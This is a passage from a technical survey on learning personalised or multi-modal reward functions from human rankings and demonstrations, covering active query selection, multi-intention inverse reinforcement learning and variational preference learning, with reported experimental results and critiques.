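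Their proof that this rule is optimal treats any further questions as a fixed list. In the example with types A, B and C, the best available question asks whether the user is of type A, and it gains 0.47 bits on average. If each answer carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, a robot following the rule would stop without asking it. But the robot could ask that question and continue only if the answer is no, which happens 10% of the time. The follow-up would then gain 1 bit, or 0.5 after the penalty, so the whole plan has an expected net gain of about 0.02 bits. Stopping early loses very little here, and the rule is still a sensible way to avoid tiring people.

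### Savings in simulation

Myers and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal and with random sets of clips. They simulated 75 pairs of users who ranked six clips at a time, and fitted two rewards to each pair's answers. One measure was how well the learned model predicted rankings of new random sets. On this, information gain did significantly better than both alternatives in LunarLander and on the Fetch robot. To match the final result of the other methods, it needed the following amounts less data:

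| Test | Saving against random questions | Saving against volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, simulated users | about 35% | about 60% |
| Fetch robot, simulated users | about 25% | about 25% |

In LunarLander, volume removal was worse than choosing at random, as its weakness for near-identical clips would suggest.

The other measure was the error in the recovered feature weights. Information gain had significantly lower error in LunarLander, but the methods did not differ significantly on the Fetch robot. Myers and colleagues suggest that the small, simple Fetch library may have made learning easy regardless of which questions were asked. Another possible reason is the shared shift in the three shelf weights, which cannot be detected by asking any question.

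Choosing questions well can save more when the library contains many uninformative ones. In the simulated test with five modes, where information gain had a very large lead, 1,000 of the 1,110 artificial trajectories lay close together. More than half of random sets of six came entirely from that cluster, and only about one in twenty included any of the ten widely scattered trajectories. A robot that records whatever it does all day might well end up with such a library, though few designers would build one on purpose.

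Myers and colleagues also trained policies, because better predictions do not automatically lead to better behaviour. For each of 75 simulated pairs in LunarLander, they trained a policy on each of the two learned rewards, then scored the policies by the 150 true rewards. Policies learned from questions chosen by information gain scored significantly higher than those learned from random questions (p < 0.05). Scores varied widely, mostly because some reward functions allow much higher scores than others, so the test compared policies for the same true reward. They did not repeat the experiment on the Fetch robot, where training by trial and error would have been unsafe.

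### Savings with people

Two online studies then compared questions chosen by information gain with random questions, using real participants. Twenty-four people took part in the LunarLander study. In the Fetch robot study, another 26 people worked in 13 pairs to rank clips of the robot. A random draw decided which member of the pair answered each question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each person or pair ranked 15 sets chosen by each method, in mixed order, and then 10 random sets for testing.

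In LunarLander, 9 or 10 chosen rankings predicted the test answers as well as 15 random ones, a saving of about 35%. On the Fetch robot, chosen questions did better early on, but random ones had nearly caught up after 15 rankings, and the saving was about 10%. The advantage of chosen questions over the whole course of learning was significant in both studies (p < 0.05).

The larger saving comes from the LunarLander study, which is the more artificial of the two. Its participants followed instructions to land gently or to stay in the air, so the study shows that the method can separate two tasks that the experimenters made different, but not how well it finds differences that people already have. The Fetch study comes closer to testing that, and its saving is one or two rankings out of 15.

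Both studies also measured only how well the learned rewards predicted further rankings. No participant saw a robot act on the rewards learned from their answers, and the test of learned policies used simulated users. Random sets are a weak baseline too, because a designer with 351 labelled clips could easily hand-pick sets that mix shelves and speeds. Neither study shows how much choosing sets by information gain would save compared with hand-picking them.

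### Other ways to get more from each answer

The best question also depends on what the robot needs to know. Another rule, max regret, picks the two plausible rewards for which mistaking one for the other would hurt the robot's performance most, then shows a person the best trajectory for each. Bıyık compared the rules on a simulated driving task with one reward per user and 20 questions. Alignment in the table is 1 when the learned weights point in exactly the same direction as the true weights.

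| Choice of questions | Alignment, pairwise comparisons | Alignment, graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Max regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Information gain recovered the weights best. But with pairwise comparisons, the best trajectory under the learned reward achieved 97% of the possible reward with information gain or max regret, and 94% with random questions, so choosing the questions carefully made little difference to how well the robot drove. Letting people say how much they preferred one trajectory helped about as much as choosing better questions, since random questions with graded answers reached 0.75.

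The person also has to wait after every answer while the robot updates its posterior and searches for the next question. *APReL*, by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, describes methods that prepare several questions at once. The highest-scoring questions are near-copies of each other, and one answer makes most of them redundant, so the methods pick a varied subset from a larger group of high-scoring questions. They save the person time but usually need more answers in total.

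### Questions for a new user

Once a system has learned what different people want, it has much less to learn about each new person. Identifying which of four equally common types someone belongs to takes two bits of information, whereas learning 13 weights from scratch takes far more. Recent work has concentrated on the easier problem of learning about a new person using what is already known about others.

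Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a latent variable, a short list of numbers inferred from that user's comparisons. To choose which comparisons to ask a new user for, they draw many possible sets from the training data and keep the set with the highest information gain about the latent variable. The user makes all the comparisons in that set, and the policy then adapts to the inferred numbers. In simulated control tasks with simulated users, this method performed as well as random selection with half as many comparisons.

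Poddar and colleagues fix the set of questions in advance, so the user does not wait between questions, but the system cannot follow up a surprising answer. Their calculation also treats every pattern of answers as equally likely, although two questions about the same disagreement will usually get matching answers. For language models, they drew between 2 and 8 questions at random from a fixed pool, so they measured the saving of one half only in simulated control.

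In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) summarise a crowd's comparisons as a few directions in which preferences vary, then use a new user's answers to weight those directions. They tested this on MO-Reacher, a simulated arm with four possible targets, where each user wants a different one. The method correctly predicted about 90% of a user's further choices, with small sets of questions as well as larger ones.

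They also left some types of user out of the training data, then asked each of these new users 30 questions. Their method, trained on answers that weren't labelled by user, predicted 94% of the new users' choices on MO-Reacher and 78% on a driving task. Poddar and colleagues' method predicted 42% and 43%, which is worse than chance. However, it also scored close to chance on MO-Reacher with types of user it was trained on, so the gap reflects how well each model learned from the training data. These comparisons are between models, and don't measure how much Kalra and colleagues gained from the choice of questions.

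Questions that separate known types can also mislead a robot about someone who fits none of them. In the example with two modes, the best single question is whether a new user prefers the top shelf or the bottom one. A user who wants the middle shelf and dislikes the other two equally will answer at random. Depending on the answer, the robot will put the chance of the first mode at 0.92 or 0.17, so either way it will be fairly confident in a mode that doesn't describe the user.

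## Can several rewards be learned by watching people act?

Ranking clips takes people's time, whereas computers often record things people do anyway, such as driving taxis and playing games. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that one reward explains all such demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) dropped that assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. Their method learns several rewards from unlabelled demonstrations. They call each reward an intention, which is the same as a mode.

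### Scoring a demonstration

The probability of a ranking depends only on the rewards of whole trajectories. A demonstration is harder to score, because what a person does at each moment also depends on what they expect to happen later. A cautious driver may change lanes long before the traffic ahead gives any obvious reason to. The learner therefore needs the long-run value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows:

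Q(s, a) = w·Φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

T is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. V(s′) is the average of Q over the actions the person might take there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model then assumes that people choose actions by the exponential rule familiar from the Bradley-Terry model:

π(a | s) = e^βQ(s, a) / Σ_a′ e^βQ(s, a′)

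Here β measures how careful the person is. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the person's choices in the whole demonstration. Changing the weights w changes Q everywhere, so the learner has to solve a planning problem again after every change. Demonstrations therefore take much more computation to process than rankings.

### One round with four drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit several intentions with expectation-maximisation, as most of the language-model mixtures do. An invented example shows one round of the algorithm. Four drivers each come up behind a slower car five times and either overtake or stay behind each time. To keep the planning simple, suppose that overtaking has no later consequences and that β is 1.

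The learner starts with a rough guess of two equally common intentions, cautious and fast. Overtaking is worth 0.41 less than staying behind under the cautious intention and 0.41 more under the fast one, so cautious drivers overtake 40% of the time and fast drivers 60%. Driver A never overtakes, which has probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under the cautious intention and 0.4⁵ = 0.010 under the fast one. The chance that A is cautious is therefore 0.078 / 0.088, or 0.88.

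| Driver | Overtakes, out of 5 | Chance of being cautious, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| D | 4 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The learner then refits both rewards to all twenty choices, weighting each choice by the probability that its driver has that intention. The cautious intention's weighted total is 11.4 choices, of which 2.9, or 25%, are overtakes, so its reward gap moves from −0.41 to −1.08. The fast intention's overtaking rate stays at about 60%. The cautious intention's mixing weight becomes the average of the four drivers' probabilities of being cautious, 0.57. The second round separates the drivers more sharply, and after several more rounds the estimated overtaking rates settle at about 10% and 67%.

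The learner found two intentions because its designer set the number to two. A single kind of driver who overtakes 40% of the time explains the data almost as well. Assuming two intentions makes the twenty choices only about four times as probable, which would not normally justify two extra unknowns.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method with several intentions on a grid with puddles in the middle. Five demonstrations came from a simulated walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Their algorithm grouped the clear cases correctly and gave one ambiguous path a 0.3 chance of coming from the walker who avoided puddles.

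They also had one person drive a simulated car in four styles, which combined hitting or avoiding other cars with leaving or staying on the road. For a new drive in one of these styles, the mixture led to a better policy than pooling all the drives or learning from the new drive alone. But the driver acted out the styles on request, so, as with the LunarLander instructions, the result shows only that the method can separate differences the experimenters introduced.

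### How many intentions?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five intentions in the puddle test, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. Surplus intentions are not always so harmless, and several later methods infer the number with a Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new diner tends to join a crowded table but sometimes starts a new one. The diners stand for demonstrations and the tables for intentions. If there are M demonstrations, and M_k of the others already belong to intention k, then before looking at what the person did:

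P(intention k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)

P(new intention) = α / (M − 1 + α)

Suppose α is 1 and nine drives are already split six and three between two intentions. A tenth drive has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the first intention, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a new one. The learner multiplies each prior by the probability of the drive under that intention's reward. If the probabilities under the three rewards are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02, the products are 0.0006, 0.0006 and 0.002, so the drive has a 62.5% chance of starting a new intention.

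The designer no longer chooses the number of intentions but still has to choose α. With α = 1, the expected number of intentions, before any behaviour is taken into account, is about 4.5 for 48 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested different values of α on simulated grids with three true intentions. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer intentions and higher values more, and both gave worse policies. Fixing the number of intentions at two or five also made results worse when the true number was different.

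Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, warn that a new cluster may mean the designer left out a feature, and that one reward might explain all the demonstrations once someone adds it.

### Poor starting points

If the two intentions in the overtaking example had started with identical rewards, the algorithm would have assigned every driver half to each, refitting would have given both the same reward again, and the two would never have separated. A random start rarely fails so completely, but it can lead to a wrong grouping that no small change improves.

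Choi and Kim encountered this problem in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), which used three simulated motorway drivers. Two liked to go fast, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third drove slowly and hit other cars. The data contained three short drives from each driver. The loss in the table is how much reward a driver would lose, on average, by following the optimal policy for the learned reward.

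| Method | Loss | Intentions found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each drive | 0.52 | n/a |
| Expectation-maximisation, at most 3 intentions | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximisation, at most 6 intentions | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Chinese restaurant process | 0.35 | 3.3 |

Given the correct number of intentions, expectation-maximisation did far worse than not grouping the drives at all. It often merged two of the drivers and got stuck in that solution. With a few extra intentions, it could separate them.

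Sorting the demonstrations before learning any rewards is a remedy that takes less computation. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) add up each trajectory's features, group the totals with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and fit a reward to each group before starting expectation-maximisation. They prove that this starting point is close to a stable solution if the groups are mostly separate in feature space. They tested the method on 100 randomly generated grids, each crossed by lanes of three materials such as water and grass, with three intentions, each favouring one material. Lower values are better in every column.

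| Start | Rounds needed | Clustering error | Reward error | Misfit to new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 20.05 |
| Clustering first | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 19.65 |
| True labels given | n/a | 0.04 | 3.65 | 19.65 |

The last column is the most worrying because the random starts fitted new demonstrations almost as well as the other starts, even though their rewards were much further from the true ones. Someone with real data can check only the fit, so they would have little reason to suspect a problem.

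Snoswell and colleagues then studied taxi journeys in Porto, using a road map with 292,604 segments. Starting with clustering cut the training time from 198 minutes to 68 and left the fit about the same. Some 85% to 90% of the drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and the other rewards differed in which suburbs and types of road they favoured. Nobody knows the drivers' true intentions, so these descriptions remain untested. An apparent driver preference could also come from a passenger asking for the cheap route.

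These methods need a short list of discrete states, such as the segments of a road map. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, identifies this as a serious limit in education and healthcare, where data such as patients' medical records can include hundreds of continuous measurements. It adapts expectation-maximisation to continuous states.

### When people act differently but want the same thing

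Clustering can also replace expectation-maximisation. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present CoMI-IRL, a method that trains a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, looks for groups without fixing the number of groups in advance, and learns one reward per group.

In one test, Mone and colleagues ran CoMI-IRL on demonstrations from six policies for Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. It found twelve groups. Each behaviour had split in two because the arm could reach with its elbow bent either way. They count this as a discovery, which it is for someone who wants to choose the elbow position. But the learned rewards represented a habit as a preference, because they penalised the other elbow position even though the true rewards depended only on where the fingertip ended up.

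The separate rewards had an average distance of 0.71 from the true reward, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a rival method limited to six behaviours. Joining each pair by taking the higher of its two rewards reduced the distance to 0.54. Someone who saw only the twelve groups would not know which ones to join. A ranking could quickly show which ones, because a person who doesn't care about elbows will rank the two kinds of clip about equally.

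### Intentions that change on the way

A driver may also change intention halfway through a trip, so that no single intention explains the whole journey. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) describes a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and switches to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which lets the intention change at every step, with a probability that depends only on the current intention. Expectation-maximisation estimates the probability of each intention at each step and refits each intention's reward to the steps that probably belong to it.

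Suppose a driver stays behind four times and then overtakes four times. As in the earlier example, cautious drivers overtake 10% of the time and fast drivers 67%, and we add a 5% chance of switching between one occasion and the next. The probability that a driver who starts out fast never switches and produces this sequence is 0.0017. For a driver who starts out cautious, the probability of switching to fast at the halfway point and producing the same sequence is 0.0049, which makes the switch nearly three times as good an explanation.

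Zhu and colleagues tested the method mainly on mice. Ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth of 127 junctions and dead ends, with water at one of them. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured a model with two intentions. One led the mice to the water and the other led them back to the entrance, and the second gradually became dominant. The method predicted the mice's moves better than a rival method in which rewards change smoothly.

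In another task, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters swapped the spouts whenever a mouse had learned which was which. The mice chose correctly 74% of the time overall. The method divided their choices into three intentions, which Zhu and colleagues named exploitation (86% correct), disengaged (64%) and exploration (56%).

The researchers chose the names themselves. They called the mice that headed for the entrance "tired", but such a mouse might equally have had enough water or felt safer there. A single reward function with thirst as an input might also explain the labyrinth data, just as a single reward function with "in a hurry" as an input can describe a driver who seemed to have two modes.

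#### What followed in 2025 and 2026

If rewards can change at any step, infinitely many sequences of rewards fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) therefore finds the sequence with the fewest switches. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (2026) studies people rather than mice, and uses switching intentions to explain how much players pay into a common pot over repeated rounds.

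Fixed switching probabilities cannot represent frustration or thirst that builds up over time. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces them with a small neural network that summarises the trajectory so far. On the thirsty mice, it gave the typical move a probability of about 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier method tested. This may overstate its advantage, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took as well as its position.

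They also applied it to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. With four intentions and no labels, the method divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. But these are stages of one job. A person who reaches for a cup and then lifts it still has the same preferences, and the model can't distinguish a new stage from a new preference.

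The data also did not determine how many intentions there were. The fit to new recordings kept improving up to six intentions, the largest number tried, but with five or more the segments were too short to interpret. Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the same labyrinth experiment in which Zhu and colleagues had found two.

### Doing without a reward

A robot meant to behave as people do may not need a reward at all, because a policy can learn directly from demonstrations which action people take in each state. However, the policy can average different people's behaviour into something none of them would do. In the left turn across traffic, suppose that after two seconds aggressive drivers have moved 20 metres and timid ones 4. If the two are equally common, a model that predicts one distance and minimises its squared error will predict 12 metres, which may be directly in front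 of the oncoming car.

Several kinds of model avoid this. Multi-modal imitation learning gives the policy a code as an extra input and trains it so that different codes produce recognisably different trajectories. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and, in many small steps, turns them into a sequence of actions, so different starting numbers can lead to a fast turn or a slow one. Mone and colleagues describe a 2025 version, the Discrete Style Diffusion Policy, which extracts a set of styles from the demonstrations and then generates actions in a chosen style.

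Self-driving cars face a related problem when predicting what other road users will do. Their predictors often output several possible paths for each nearby car, each with a probability. A common training method corrects only the path closest to the one the driver took, so the other paths can cover different manoeuvres. In the left-turn example, two paths of 20 and 4 metres would cover both kinds of driver exactly. A common score also counts only the closest path, so a predictor can score well even if its probabilities are poor.

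Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a multi-modal imitation method that must be given the number of behaviours and a few labelled examples of each. The demonstrations came from trained policies for five simulated robots. The table shows how well each method's groups matched the true policies, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Robot | True number of policies | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, set to 12 |
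|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Ess-InfoGAIL also lost some of the variety that such methods are meant to keep. It usually learned only one elbow position for each of Reacher's six behaviours, although the demonstrations contained both. But the comparison gives little evidence about whether to learn rewards. Ordinary clustering with the correct number of groups also scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper, so much of CoMI-IRL's advantage comes from sorting the trajectories first. That sorting would help just as much if someone trained a separate policy for each group.

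### What a reward adds

A reward can guide behaviour in situations that no demonstration covered. If a bridge in Porto closes, a planner can use a taxi driver's road preferences to find new routes, but a policy that only copies the driver's turns has no example to follow at the diversion. In newly generated grids, the rewards learned by Bighashdel and colleagues' method still led to better policies than those learned by older methods. The test did not include directly copied policies, so it shows only that some rewards transfer better than others.

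People can also read and edit a simple reward. Choi and Kim recorded four players of a *Mario Bros.* game with different habits. The reward learned for a player who collected coins and avoided fights gave +1.00 for a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy. Someone who objected to either number could change it, but they would need an experiment to find the same preference inside a diffusion policy.

The same behaviour can fit several rewards. A driver who keeps to the right may like the right lane, dislike the left one or be preparing to exit, and all three rewards predict the same driving until the exit has passed. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show how a learner can conclude too much from such evidence. After one demonstration of a short path that missed the puddles, their algorithm inferred that the walker disliked puddles, because such a dislike made the path more probable, though the walker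 might have missed them by chance.

Using a direct model removes the need to choose between such explanations. It also removes the second stage of training, in which a policy learns to maximise the reward and may lose variety. In tests with a single intention, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that deriving a policy from a reward was less stable than optimising the policy directly. A direct model is the natural choice for predicting a cyclist's next two seconds, since a car can avoid the cyclist without knowing the cyclist's preferences. The case for learning rewards is stronger when a machine has to act on someone's behalf in places where that person has never been.

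### Demonstrations or rankings?

Demonstrations are better evidence than rankings when people are good at the task and free to do it as they like. A taxi journey in which the driver makes fifty real choices between two turns can provide up to fifty bits of information, compared with 9.5 for a ranking of six clips. One person makes all fifty choices on one trip, and this link between them helps to tell modes apart. A demonstration can also reveal a route or a manoeuvre that nobody thought to put in the library of clips.

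Demonstrations are a worse guide to what people prefer when people can't perform it. Someone who has never landed a simulated spacecraft will crash it, but can still tell a gentle landing from a rough one. Rajasekaran and colleagues point out that physical limits and short attention often prevent people from demonstrating a task consistently. If some users are clumsy with a robot arm, a method that looks for several intentions may mistake their clumsiness for a separate intention and learn to reproduce it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for learning from several people, none of whom has to be an expert.

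Circumstances can hide preferences as well. In heavy traffic, a fast driver and a cautious one both crawl at the same speed, so no algorithm can use those recordings to tell them apart. If the drivers are asked to rank clips instead, the clips can include an empty road, where their preferences could show.

Even a skilled and unhindered driver may be the wrong model for a machine. Work by Basu and colleagues suggests that passengers want a car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that learns from recordings of their own driving will learn the wrong style, however many recordings it has.

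## What if people differ by degree instead of falling into a few types?

Drivers probably vary smoothly in how much room they leave, with many in the middle, rather than coming in two kinds. A mixture can approximate such a population if it has enough modes. Suppose the users of the hall have favourite positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that position and the robot's path. If the robot always goes down the middle, the average loss is 0.33. Two modes, at −0.5 and 0.5, reduce it to 0.083, and five modes reduce it to 0.013.

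Five modes are plenty for one trait, but the number of modes needed multiplies when people differ in several. If users also vary independently in the speed they like and in how close they let the robot come, five levels of each trait make 125 combinations, and the learner needs data about every one. A continuous latent variable, z, would describe the same population with a list of three numbers for each person. The reward then depends on both the behaviour and z. People with similar values of z have similar rewards, so each person's answers also help the learner estimate the rewards of people like them.

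### Variational preference learning

Nobody observes z, so a learner has to infer it from a person's preferences. In variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues train two neural networks together. The first, an encoder, reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a normal distribution over z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the list. The second takes a piece of behaviour and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and outputs a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns rewards into choice probabilities as usual.

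In the hall, z could be a single number, the user's favourite position. If someone prefers −1 to 0 and 0 to 1, the encoder might output a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Without useful answers, it should output something close to the prior, which describes the whole population before anyone has answered. The usual prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

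Training repeatedly picks a person, gives the encoder a set of that person's answers, and adjusts both networks to increase

E[log P(answer | z)] − β · KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the reward network predicts the person's answers. The second is a penalty with weight β. Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is the prior, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single latent number and the usual prior, it equals

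KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The encoder's output for the left-hand user has a penalty of 1.15, while repeating the prior has a penalty of 0. When β is 1, the whole objective is a lower bound on the log of the answers' probability averaged over every possible z, a quantity that is too hard to compute directly. The penalty also keeps people's values of z in the region that the prior covers, which is useful because Poddar and colleagues train their policy on values drawn from the prior. The policy takes z as an extra input, so a single policy can serve everybody without retraining for new users.

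The learner doesn't need anyone's name or age, but it does need to know which answers came from the same person.

### Rewards of different sizes

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z could give rewards of very different sizes. If a simulated user always prefers a bowl on the desk to a bowl on the sofa, a reward gap of 5 predicts that choice with probability 0.993 and a gap of 10 with probability 0.99995, so the data barely distinguish the two. One user's rewards for three locations might then be 10, 5 and 0, while another's are 2, 1 and 0. A policy trained on both users' rewards will adjust mostly to the first user's.

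Their remedy replaces each reward with the probability that this user would prefer the state s to another state s′, averaged over a sample of up to 1,000 states:

r̃(s, z) = E_s′[P(s preferred to s′ | z)]

If the sample is only the three locations, and comparing a location with itself counts as one half, the first user's scores run from 0.17 to 0.83 and the second's from 0.30 to 0.70. The first range is now 1.6 times as wide as the second, down from five times.

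This new score is the Borda count computed for one person at a time, and it has the same weaknesses. These weaknesses do little harm when each user gets their own behaviour, but they matter if a designer averages the scores to choose one behaviour for everybody.

In a maze where users wanted a robot to reach different places, the robot succeeded more often with the rescaled rewards than with the raw ones. Dividing each user's rewards by their average worked very badly. Dividing all users' rewards by the single largest reward worked fairly well in the maze, and in a task with a robot arm it worked about as well as the full remedy.

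### Results with simulated users

Each robot task in Poddar and colleagues' experiments depended on a user's preference, such as where to put a box or a bowl. In the maze, a policy trained on a single reward went to the wrong place, while the variational method did about as well as a policy that was given the goal. The method also worked with ten possible goals, and with 100 users who each ranked five places for a bowl in their own order.

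In another task, a robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted things either by material or by function. With a single reward, the robot put objects in the right place when both kinds of user agreed, but followed only one kind when they disagreed. With the variational method, it could follow both, but it needed enough questions, because an answer about an object that everyone puts in the same place gives no information about the user.

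The language tests used two datasets. In the first, Pets, all simulated users like birds best and rabbits least, but some prefer dogs to cats and others the reverse. The second uses UltraFeedback, and each simulated user cares about only one of its criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness.

| Test set | Language model | Single reward | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
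| UltraFeedback, two types of user | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types of user | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The figures are accuracies at predicting choices. The gap of 25 points or more with two types is larger than we should expect in ordinary use, because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed. A single reward gives both types the same answer, so it can be right only about half the time on these pairs. When all the data came from one type of user, the two methods scored 77.0% and 77.2%, so the latent variable did no harm where it wasn't needed. The variational method still did better than the single reward after the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers that the encoder read, so it can tolerate some careless answers.

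All of these users came from a list of distinct types. The experiments therefore show that a continuous variable can represent types, even many of them, but they don't test how well it represents people who differ by degree. On UltraFeedback, Poddar and colleagues also set β to zero, so the penalty did not contribute to those results.

### Posterior collapse

A reward network that receives z can learn to ignore it. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives everyone the same distribution over z, usually the prior, and the reward network predicts answers from the options alone, so the model fits a single reward to everyone.

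The training objective can favour ignoring z. Suppose two groups disagree on one question in ten, where one group picks the first option with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.12. Knowing someone's group improves the average log probability by 0.33 on that question, but by only 0.03 averaged over all ten. If β is 1, any encoding of the group adds a larger penalty than the improvement it brings, so training does best without z.

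Reducing β does not reliably solve the problem. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the variational method on Llama 3 models with three values of β, the smallest being 0.0000003. With four types of UltraFeedback user, the latent variable collapsed at every setting. They suggest two reasons. Noisy judgements of long texts are hard to compress into a few useful numbers, so the reward network may learn to ignore z early on. The network can also predict many answers from the request and response alone. Once z no longer helps with prediction, only the penalty still acts on the encoder, and even a tiny penalty can push the encoder's output towards the prior.

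Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting "active units", the latent numbers whose means vary noticeably between users. They also replaced each user's z with random noise, which barely changed the predictions in collapsed runs.

#### Swapping the answers

Another test creates an imaginary user by swapping the preferred and rejected options in every comparison a real user made. A working encoder should distinguish the two users, since they disagree on every comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the Pets data, the swapped user's mean was roughly the original mean with its sign reversed, and the standard deviation stayed the same. In a collapsed 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the answers changed neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

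Kim and Kim built their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, on this pattern. It has three parts:

- An extra penalty pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the spreads alike. Its main term is ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the means. It equals 0 when they point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, as they do after a collapse.
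- A series of reversible transformations, called a flow, bends the encoder's normal distribution into a more complicated shape. Whatever reverses when the answers are swapped controls how the flow shifts z, and whatever stays the same controls how it stretches z.
- The latent variable rescales and shifts the network's representation of a response, where the original method simply added z to the input.

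The table compares the methods on UltraFeedback with β at 0.000003, a setting that suited the original method relatively well.

| Model and users | Single reward | Variational | Swap-guided | Active units, variational | Active units, swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, two types | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| 3 billion parameters, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
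| 8 billion parameters, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

On Pets, the remedy raised the larger model's accuracy from 75% to 100%.

With four types, the swap-guided version prevented collapse and gained about five points, but with two types it gained only a point. The original method had not collapsed with two types, and around 90% of its latent numbers varied between users, yet it predicted choices no better than a single reward. So a latent variable can carry information about people that the reward network doesn't use, and variation between users alone can't show that personalisation works. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. A single reward scored 62% here and about 50% in their test, which suggests that Kim and Kim's data include many pairs on which the two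 types agree.

Kim and Kim also tested the parts separately, using the larger model and four types of user. The extra penalty alone left every latent number inactive. The flow alone gave 59.1% accuracy with 11% of latent numbers active, and adding the penalty raised these figures to 62.1% and 94%. Adding the third part instead of the penalty gave almost the same result, 62.1% and 93%. The flow therefore seems essential, while either of the other parts can supplement it. The third part mattered more in a separate test on the smaller model with a quarter of the preferences reversed, where accuracy was 61.4% with it and 58.1% without it.

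### Shared preference directions

Poddar and colleagues let a network decide how z affects the reward. A simpler choice is to make the reward a weighted sum of a few shared directions:

r_i(ξ) = k_i1 (w₁·φ(ξ)) + k_i2 (w₂·φ(ξ)) + …

Here φ(ξ) is a list of numbers describing the trajectory, the directions w are the same for everyone, and the weights k_i belong to person i. One direction might run from slow to fast and another from left to right. With 1,000 people and 4,096 features, learning a separate reward for each person takes about 4.1 million weights in total. A model with five shared directions takes 20,480 numbers for the directions and 5,000 for the people. Such models are called low-rank, because a table of everyone's rewards for every option can be rebuilt from a few of its columns.

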